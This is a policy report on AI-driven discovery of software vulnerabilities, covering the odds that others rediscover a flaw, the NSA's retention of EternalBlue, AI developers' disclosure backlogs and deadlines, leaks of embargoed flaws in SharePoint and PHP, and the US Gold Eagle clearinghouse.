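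*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models below the frontier could find 95 flaws that AI had already found in real software. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 84. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66, so price will not stop many attackers. Aspen Digital described a similar result outside the laboratory, where the security engineer Niels Provos used older Claude models to replicate findings by Mythos. He ran them inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its search.

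Repeated runs may also agree more on real flaws than on false alarms. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, 85% of the scanner's known flaws that a model found at least once appeared in all five runs. Half of the models' other findings appeared in only one run. Some of those were presumably mistakes, but an agency would most want the real flaws that appear in only one run out of five.

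### Flaws that stay hard to find

No model found 11 of the 95 flaws in *HoF-Bench*. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported an even lower success rate on six flaws linked to Mythos. Although the researchers told each model which file to search, which removes much of the work, GPT-5.5 found only two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, found none. The experiment used last spring's models and could not separate a model's ability from the effects of its setup and search time.

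*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a larger and more recent test, gave seven models the same budget to find bugs in parts of Windows without the source code. This is closer to the work of an agency studying a commercial product. OpenAI's Sol found 116 different bugs, Claude Opus 56 and Grok 25. Three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each, and OpenAI's smaller Luna found 4. Across 84 search campaigns, the number of functions a model examined had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found.

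This is the best evidence that "nobody but us" can still hold, at least for a while. If weaker models can't make up the difference by searching longer, some flaws are out of reach for anyone without the strongest model. But an agency rarely has that model to itself, because the developer and its partners and customers use it too. The agency's advantage is clearest before a release, during the 30 days when the government may have a model that even the partners don't. After that, its advantage depends on how soon rivals catch up. Aspen Digital cited an AISI estimate that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months.

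Others may take longer to find flaws in obscure software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argued in April that models do best on code like the code they trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weakest on software such as industrial controls, medical devices and the systems of regional banks. Fewer people search such software, too, so the X-ray program could have a much lower k than Linux. The essay also warned that an attacker who knows the field could supply the expertise the model lacks, and someone who wants to hold hospitals to ransom would have good reason to learn about X-ray software.

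The chance that someone else finds a flaw may also depend on how the agency found it. If the NSA's mathematicians discovered a flaw through years of work on encryption, it could be a long time before anyone else finds it. But if an analyst found the missing size check by using Mythos to examine the program, someone else with Mythos could do the same, so the agency has little reason to believe that it alone knows about the flaw.

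### Whether flaws are few or many

The chance of rediscovery also depends on how many flaws there are to find. Ablon and Bogart described a 2014 disagreement about this between two security experts. Bruce Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while Dan Geer thought they were sparse enough for the US government to buy up the market and so get them fixed.

Suppose the X-ray program has 20 serious flaws, all equally easy to find, and the NSA is keeping one secret. If other people find 10 of them, there is an even chance that the NSA's is among them. If the program has 2,000 flaws and others find 10, the chance is one in 200. The NSA's flaw is much more likely to stay secret in the second case, but reporting it would also help the hospitals much less, because attackers would have 1,999 other flaws to choose from.

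When there are many flaws, an agency has less need for any particular one. This counts against the conclusion some people draw, that agencies may as well keep flaws when there are many. If the program has 2,000 flaws and the NSA has a model that finds them quickly, it can report the missing size check and look for another way into the foreign clinic. The hospitals' gain from the report and the NSA's loss are both small.

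The older evidence on whether patching uses up the supply of flaws is mixed. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws did much good in the long run. Ozment's dissertation on the operating system OpenBSD found that the rate of discovery was falling over time, as it should if a program is running out of flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery to measure how hard flaws in Chromium and Firefox were to find, and concluded that discovery and patching made things harder for attackers.

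AI has revealed more flaws than most people thought existed. The kernel's developers patched more than a thousand in a single month this autumn, after decades of expert scrutiny. That could mean that thousands more remain, or that models are clearing a backlog that will run out. No one can tell which unless the number found each month falls while the searching continues at the same pace. New code also brings new flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw secret today can't know whether it is one of thousands or one of the last few, and as developers patch the others, searchers will have fewer other flaws to find instead.

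### EternalBlue

A secret flaw can also get out through theft, as happened with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It needed no action by the user, so an attack could spread from one computer to the next. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. One called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". At first it often crashed the computers it attacked, which could have alerted their owners. Officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept using it.

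In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were. In January 2017 they advertised a set of Windows tools for sale. The Washington Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft postponed its February patches and released a fix on March 14 for the versions of Windows it still supported. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue online for anyone to download.

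WannaCry appeared on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The National Audit Office, which reviews British public spending, found that the infected health organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, largely stopped the attack by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

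On June 27, hackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Both governments later identified the hackers as Russian military officers. NotPetya also demanded payment, but it was designed to destroy data. It spread using two stolen NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it into computers that had the March patch, so a single unpatched machine could endanger a whole company. Its victims included the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

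Microsoft patched EternalBlue's flaw before either attack, and nobody is known to have found it independently in the five years the NSA kept it secret. If rediscovery had been the only risk, the secrecy would have done no known harm. But if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years to patch or replace their computers instead of two months, though some would still not have done so. Criminals could also have built an exploit from the patch, as they often do, but that would have taken more work than using the one the thieves gave them, which the NSA had spent years making reliable.

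Some other flaws in the leak were known outside the NSA. Herr and his colleagues noted that attackers had already been using one of five serious ones, and that the software's maker had patched it. They warned against reading much into that 20% rate, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five represent. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the hackers might have copied them from an NSA attack on their own computers, as any target of an exploit has a chance to do.

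Theft would add its own yearly risk to the formula. Unlike rediscovery, a single theft could expose every flaw an agency has kept. If the agency had 300, software makers would need 300 patches at the same time. Ablon and Bogart suggested that an agency may need only a few spare exploits for any one program and could report the rest. But they noted that once a flaw becomes public, other researchers search the same part of the code and may find the flaws the agency kept.

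## From a model's finding to an installed patch

Other people may soon find whatever a model has found, so the hospitals' safety depends on how quickly a patch reaches their computers. An AI developer that searches other people's software has to check each finding, tell the software's maker, wait for a patch and decide when to publish the details. Models have made the search quick, but people still do most of the other steps.

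### Checking the findings

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic sends candidates to six outside security firms. A firm tries to reproduce the problem and, if it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the program's maintainers.

The flaws the model reports are usually real but often less serious than it rates them. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic and the firms had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved the rating. Without the check, maintainers might have treated nearly 500 less serious flaws as urgent and spent time on 165 that did not exist.

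Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. By November, these made up 3,225 of its 5,087 reports. Maintainers learn of flaws sooner this way, but they have to check the reports themselves. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes that work for PHP, the programming language behind most websites. A small group of volunteers and contractors reads every report and tries to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Between July and October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

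Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every report that an automated system produces. Staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected software, and alert the right teams if it does. Any company would want to do this, but it gives OpenAI a head start over everyone else who uses the software.

### Deadlines and exceptions

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers 90 days to fix flaws that the company reports before January 1, 2027. For later reports, the deadline is 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic aims to share details publicly at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner. It generally holds back the full technical details for 30 days after a patch to give users time to install it.

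A maker whose repair is progressing can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets 7 days, and perhaps another 7. If a maker does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator, and goes public when the deadline passes. Anthropic can also move a deadline in "extenuating circumstances", such as an exceptionally difficult repair.

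Suppose the X-ray company lets Anthropic search its program, Claude finds the missing size check, and Anthropic reports it on January 11, 2027. The deadline is February 10, or February 24 with an extension. The company took 70 days to produce a patch in the original example, so here the patch would be ready on March 22. Unless Anthropic made an exception, anyone could read about the flaw for 26 days before the hospitals had a patch to install, even with the extension.

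There is still a decent case for the shorter deadline. When several people with similar models find the same flaw within days, keeping it secret for long mostly helps any attackers among them. Anthropic said in May that high or critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, so 30 days should be enough for a software maker that starts immediately. But that average presumably covers only the flaws already patched. A short deadline is also much easier for Google to meet than for a small company with few programmers.

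OpenAI does not commit to strict timelines, and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It makes exceptions if there is credible evidence of attacks, if it cannot reach the maker, or if the maker has not "acted with appropriate diligence". The X-ray company would get its 70 days and might get 300, depending on what OpenAI thought of its diligence. The hospitals could not count on disclosure by any set date.

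### Proving a finding without revealing it

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. For each flaw, staff write a document giving the project, the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it, and the company publishes the document's hash. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report goes out, it also shows the flaw's severity. Anthropic names the project and publishes the document only when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then check that the document's hash matches the one in the ledger, which shows that nobody has changed the text.

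The ledger is weaker evidence of timing, because the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. An outsider would need a saved copy of the page to confirm when Anthropic had the finding. The hash also can't show whether Anthropic told anyone else, including a government, about the flaw in the meantime.

Outsiders can at least see when ledger entries stall. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that 10 flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Garrity also thought the policy contradicted itself, because it called for details as soon as a patch came out but full details only after a 45-day wait. Most likely, a short notice comes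 first and the technical explanation later, but the policy could be clearer.

A spy agency could publish the same kind of ledger for the flaws it keeps, with a hash for each one. Readers could then count the flaws without learning what they are. The American government's reports on its equities process leave out that count.

### Two separate counts

Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, mostly in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated this figure, the project's best known, on June 2. It is a count of flaws found, not flaws patched, though some partners clearly fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A company fixing its own code can assign its own staff and does not have to persuade anyone else that the flaw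 is real.

Separately, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The search found 6,202 high or critical flaws, by the model's own estimate. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic and its reviewers had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

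Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within their 90 days, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and open-source maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. Anthropic's latest update (2026) covers flaws of every severity up to November 2, so the fair comparison is with its May figures for every severity, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reproduced.

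| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled.

### How the backlog grows

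Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on November 2 and maintainers had kept patching at the same pace, they would have needed nearly four years to clear it.

That is probably too pessimistic. Some of the unchecked reports describe flaws that do not exist, Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, and maintainers may get faster as models write more of the patches. But Anthropic is only one of the companies sending maintainers reports.

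The same arithmetic shows how a deadline affects a single project. Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports a month, fixes 8, and handles them in order. The queue grows by 12 a month. After two months it holds 24 flaws, or three months' work, so every later report will miss a 90-day deadline. With a 30-day deadline, reports start to miss it after about 20 days. A shorter deadline makes the maintainers publish sooner, but it does not increase the number of flaws they can fix each month.

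Sensible maintainers would handle the most serious reports first. If only 5 of the 20 are serious, they can fix those 5 on time every month and let the minor ones pile up, which would do fairly little harm. This works only if they can tell which reports are serious, and the model's own severity ratings are too high to be a reliable guide. An attacker can also sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious one.

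Money and organisation can raise the number of fixes. On June 25 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a shared security response team for important open-source projects, with about 20 founding members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports where it can. But a person who understands the program still has to check whether the patch breaks something else, which can take a long time, as the PHP flaws later showed.

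### A store of zero-days that nobody planned

Every flaw waiting in this queue is a zero-day. By November 2, Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings and the company had reported 1,862 of them to maintainers, leaving 4,147 that it had not reported. Somebody else had already reported some of these, and maintainers would not bother to fix some others, so Anthropic was holding back fewer than 4,147 flaws. Anthropic says there are still many, and that it lacks the capacity to report them.

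Anthropic knows about most of the 4,458 flaws that have been reported to maintainers but not patched. By comparison, the private group that Ablon and Bogart studied built 207 exploits in fourteen years. A flaw is not yet an exploit, and most of the flaws on Anthropic's list are probably of little use to a spy. But Anthropic, which set out to protect software, now has a list that any intelligence service would like to read and a model that can turn some of those flaws into exploits.

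Anthropic's list of these flaws puts users at risk even though the company has no spying mission and, as far as anyone knows, no wish to keep the flaws. A thief could copy the list, as the Shadow Brokers copied the NSA's tools, an employee could leak it, or a government could ask for it. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not provide for giving the list to intelligence agencies, but does not rule it out.

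Reporting all the flaws at once would only move them from a well-funded company to hundreds of projects, some of which keep private reports in an ordinary mailbox. Anthropic's policy of agreeing a pace with each project before sending many reports is therefore reasonable, and it exempts flaws that attackers are already using. But if Anthropic paces its reports without also pacing its search, its own backlog of unreported findings grows. The number of candidate flaws rose by nearly 15,000 between May and November, more than four times the rise in reports.

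The argument for searching ahead is that a developer can't pick out the worst flaws until it has found them all, and that others will search the same code whatever Anthropic does. Those are good reasons to search a project once, but weaker reasons to keep searching when its maintainers already have more than they can handle, because a finding protects nobody until someone acts on it. Garrity calculated in June that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates, and expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws first. The security company AISLE had already done so in at least one case, finding and fixing a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

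### Why makers tell some people early

When a patch is nearly ready, the maker often tells distributors and security companies about the flaw before telling the public. Distributors need time to package the new version for their users, and security companies want to write rules that detect or block attacks. If the maker waited until release day to tell them, many users would hear about the flaw before they could do anything about it.

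If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 18% with 20 recipients and about 63% with 100. Real recipients differ in how careful they are, so these numbers are only illustrative, but sharing a flaw with many companies can be risky even when each one is trustworthy.

*PHP2Shell*, a post by Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, warns that putting protections in place too soon can also expose a flaw, even if nobody breaks a promise on purpose. If a firewall suddenly starts blocking one odd kind of request, anyone who notices can guess that the request does something harmful.

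### SharePoint, July 2025

Since 2008, Microsoft has given selected security companies advance details of flaws in its software through the Microsoft Active Protections Program. In 2012, it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after details of a Windows flaw leaked.

The more damaging suspected leak concerned SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a Berlin hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro, which passed the details to Microsoft. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro said Microsoft told programme members about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft later dated the first attempted attacks to July 7, a day before it released its patches.

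The patches were incomplete, and attackers found a way round them. Large-scale attacks began around July 18, and Microsoft started issuing emergency fixes two days later. Attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the Chinese state, which denied involvement.

Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked, and Childs thought a leak was the most likely explanation. The timing fits well, because the attacks began on the day of the last notice and someone with Microsoft's advance details could have prepared a way round the patch. But people had known since the contest in May that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a capable group could have searched for it independently. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed a leak. In August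 it stopped giving sample exploit code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members would instead get only a written description when the patch came out.

That change suggests Microsoft worried about careless members and also about members that a government could force to hand over a flaw, even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement in good faith.

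### PHP, October 2026

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed signs of a memory problem in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers could not agree on how to handle it. Nobody had a working attack, and each proposed fix would have broken older programs, made it easier to crash servers, or forced changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and feared shipping the wrong fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

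On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that the problem let a stranger take over a server. Calif was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. All three found the flaw separately, although it had produced no known attack in two years.

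The team made fixing the flaw its top priority, and the flaw stayed secret for ten weeks. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged that those involved "almost pulled it off". The planned release date for this flaw and a related one was October 22.

The flaws' official identifiers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes a post on the forum Hacker News, which added that attackers could use the flaws to take over servers. The post gave the wrong severity score and no technical details, but attackers could still learn from it which program to search and what sort of mistake to look for, and by then they had models that could do the searching.

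The team moved the release forward by one day rather than releasing the fix at once, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it. At about 20:00 UTC, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies had spread, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026).

Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, then shipped fixes to its customers before the embargo ended. The PHP Foundation accused it of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argued that those reports did not hold up.

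The evidence of earlier attacks is thin but hard to dismiss. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attempt four days before the patches. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dated the first attempts to October 17, three days before the identifiers leaked. If that date is right, either somebody had leaked the flaw earlier or an attacker had found it independently. After three discoveries in August, a fourth would not be surprising. An early attempt could also have been a test by someone who was in on the secret.

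Lorenc's defence depends on that evidence. If attackers already had the flaw, Chainguard's customers had good reason to want the fix. But shipping it gave other attackers a chance to find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one, while users of other distributors were still waiting. Once a member of an embargo suspects that the flaw is no longer secret, it has a reason to protect its own customers first.

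The patches came out on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report. Anthropic's new rules for serious flaws would have allowed 44 days, including an extension. By the end, the maintainers had people working on the repair full time and around the clock, so a shorter deadline would probably have meant either rushing the fix or disclosing the flaw before a fix was ready.

Operators still had to install the patch. InfoQ described them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. The project released fixes for only four recent versions, and many servers run older ones. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anybody has installed it.

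### Governments on the early-notice list

Some government agencies get early notice of software flaws. Bloomberg reported in June 2013 that Microsoft told American intelligence agencies about flaws before it released fixes. A Microsoft spokesman said the purpose was to give governments "an early start" on assessing and reducing risk. Two unnamed US officials told Bloomberg that the warnings also let the United States exploit software sold to foreign governments, and that Microsoft did not ask how agencies used them.

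Practice varies between companies. Intel learned in 2017 that its processors had the flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre, and told several large customers, some of them Chinese. It did not tell the American government's cyber response team until the news had leaked in January 2018. The delay kept the NSA's hackers from learning of the flaws through that team, but it also left the agencies that defend networks no time to prepare.

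OpenAI's policy lets the company report a flaw to CISA and similar bodies in the United States and abroad without the maker's consent, "in addition to, or instead of," telling the maker. Britain's NCSC, part of GCHQ, is one such body. Anthropic's policy doesn't list government bodies, but the outside coordinator it turns to when a maker doesn't reply could be one, or have close links to one. CISA sponsors the best-known coordinator in the United States, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Flaws can also reach the US government through Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse.

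Financial regulators have also wanted earlier notice. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that they had privately pressed for Mythos findings to be shared outside the partner programme, and listed the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England among the bodies monitoring the model. These agencies don't hack, but the Treasury sits on the board that decides which flaws the American government keeps secret.

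In the PHP case, the NCSC and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's institutions, issued emergency warnings before the patch was available. Both warnings came after the leak, so they do not show whether either agency knew about the flaws in August.

If an American agency that hacks had been on the list in August, it could have used the flaw against foreign servers for up to 71 days without going to the equities board, because PHP's maintainers already knew about it. The agency would not have had to argue for keeping the flaw secret, because the embargo already kept it secret.

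Warning governments about a flaw is still useful. CISA can tell hospitals to have staff ready to install a patch on a particular day, and an agency watching foreign hackers may be the only one to notice that they have started using the flaw. Under Anthropic's policy, such use would cut the deadline to seven days.

Most of the benefit needs only a few days' notice and very little detail. A hospital can book staff to install a patch on Thursday evening without knowing that the X-ray program fails to check the size of an image. A maker could give defensive agencies the product's name and the release date a week ahead, and withhold the technical details unless it needs their help. It could also require recipients to promise not to use the flaw or pass it to colleagues who would. That promise would be easier to believe from CISA than from the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency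 that does its own hacking.

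## Official collection points for unpatched flaws

In the United States, a software maker can decide whether to warn a government about a flaw before the patch is ready. China removed that choice in 2021, and the European Union removed part of it in September 2026. The US government's collection point, Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026, and reporting to it is voluntary.

| | Gold Eagle | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
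|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | Makers of software and network equipment must | Makers of products containing software must |
| What | Mainly flaws found with AI | Every flaw in their products | Flaws that attackers are already using |
| How fast | No deadline | 2 days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report |
| To whom | A clearinghouse led by the Treasury | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
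| Who else sees it | Not published | The police ministry and the national response team, and through the latter probably the state security ministry | Response teams in other EU countries where the product is sold |
| Ban on use for attack | None of its own, though a 2015 law limits the use of some reports | None that binds the state | None stated |

Suppose the X-ray company sells its program in all three places and learns of the missing size check on January 11, 2027. It must tell the Chinese ministry by January 13. It must report the flaw to the EU only if attackers start using it, and it never has to tell Gold Eagle.

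### How Gold Eagle handles a report

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director and the heads of the NSA and CISA. The White House announced it on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. Its announcement (White House, 2026) credits the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department but does not mention the NSA.

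Gold Eagle is supposed to keep teams from duplicating work on the same program, check that reported flaws are real, and get the worst ones fixed first. It relies on an older system called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020. VINCE is a website where people report flaws, anonymously if they like, and coordinators and software makers work on them together.

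Lawyers disagreed at first about whether reports go to Gold Eagle or VINCE first. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* described reports entering through VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) described Gold Eagle sorting AI-generated reports and passing selected ones to VINCE. CISA's account in August supports the K&L Gates description. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) says that Gold Eagle sorts reports first, and those that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. Ordinary reports should still go straight to VINCE.

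Three researchers with similar models might find the missing size check in the same week. One might call it a crash, another a memory error, and the third might show that it lets a stranger take over the computer. Gold Eagle should recognise that they found the same flaw and open a single case, so the X-ray company's few programmers read one report instead of three. Engineers from government and industry would then rank the flaw against others and help repair it.

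The duplicate reports would also let the clearinghouse directly measure how often flaws are rediscovered, which outside researchers have struggled to do. The equities board could use such figures to judge whether an undisclosed flaw is likely to stay secret. But if the NSA saw the reports, it would also learn when one of its own secret flaws was about to be patched, and could hurry to use it.

Gold Eagle also searches for flaws itself. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a senior White House official told reporters it would use closed models, including Mythos. Flaws found this way need more careful handling than those researchers send in. A researcher whose report led to no patch would notice and could complain, but if a government team found the flaw, perhaps nobody outside would know about it.

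### Who gets the warnings

When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a way to tell affected organisations about flaws without the information leaking, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. That system would need a list of recipients, with the same risks as the lists that software makers keep. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the government had not said which infrastructure operators would see findings, how long participants would keep them from everyone else, or whether a software company could warn its own customers.

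The government has not named the companies participating in Gold Eagle. Anthropic has said it will take part, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch, and it would be an obvious supplier given its backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws. WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share security information, has also said it takes part, and it told members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that they could apply to join directly. A small utility or hospital that belongs to no such group may hear about a flaw only when the public does.

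Even after a prompt warning, someone still has to install the patch. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to do so, and its revised guidance gives them between three and 60 days depending on severity, according to *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026). It can't order most hospitals to patch, and a national ranking may also suit them badly. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, argued in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that no central body can rank patches in a single order that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

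### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Moussouris still thinks a clearinghouse could do real good if the government runs it well. She doubts it can do much to coordinate the search for flaws, because researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," she told Cybersecurity Dive in August. She thinks a more realistic goal is to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's searches.

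Chainguard's Dan Lorenc doubted the need to check whether reports are real, since people who use models like Mythos have become much better at filtering out false alarms. Anthropic's figures partly support him, since about nine in ten of the serious flaws its reviewers checked were real. But PHP's security team found that checking is still worthwhile when reports come from people less careful than Anthropic.

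Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the government didn't need to step in. Private groups had already started similar projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Stamos also pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, before the administration cut the agency's staff and froze many of its partnerships. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead of putting the Treasury in charge.

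CISA replies that it helps run Gold Eagle, which supplements private efforts and does not replace them. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the Treasury's role. Moussouris objected that the Treasury has no experience coordinating repairs and lacks the trust that researchers have built with the CERT Coordination Center over decades. That complaint about skill is fair, but the Treasury poses less risk of misuse than the NSA because it doesn't break into foreign networks and loses nothing when a maker fixes a flaw.

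The shortage of people is harder to solve. Moussouris said the coordination center could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. A spokesman for its parent institute said automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached the center. That should help with sorting, but an analyst still has to persuade a maker to act, and the maker still has to write the patch.

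Companies may also choose not to take part in Gold Eagle. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, pointed to an earlier federal system, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attacks. By 2024, participation had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants, and one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. The group concluded that developers should give models directly to software's defenders, as Anthropic did through Glasswing. Gold Eagle might hold companies' interest better, because a flaw report can lead to a repair and so is more useful than a list of suspicious addresses. Still, Lorenc expected most people to go to the software's maker first and to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needed national coordination.

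Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, was more hopeful. He told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that small operators such as town governments could benefit most, because they can't search for flaws themselves. They can use the system without contributing to it. Larger companies must decide whether to report unfixed flaws in their own products. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that did.

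By early December, neither the Treasury nor CISA appeared to have published how many reports Gold Eagle had received or how many had led to a patch. The public signs of activity since August are mostly outreach, such as a September notice in Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) urging transit agencies to review the initiative. Moussouris had advised the government to measure patching rates before the system started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes figures for both its reports and the patches it knows of, although they are unflattering.

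### Whether the NSA may use what arrives

No published rule made for Gold Eagle bars the NSA from using a reported flaw to break into foreign systems. The order in the Federal Register directs the clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate their repair, but neither the order nor the White House's announcement limits what agencies do with the reports before the flaws are fixed. At the end of July, K&L Gates found no government guidance on confidentiality or on how Gold Eagle would handle the data.

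The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a ban. It lets federal agencies use information that companies share, including descriptions of flaws, "solely for" certain purposes, such as protecting computer systems, identifying threats and preventing serious physical or economic harm. Foreign espionage isn't on the list, so the NSA would have trouble defending the use of a company's report to hack a foreign ministry. It could more easily defend hacking a criminal or other hacking group, because its lawyers could say that the break-in served to identify a threat.

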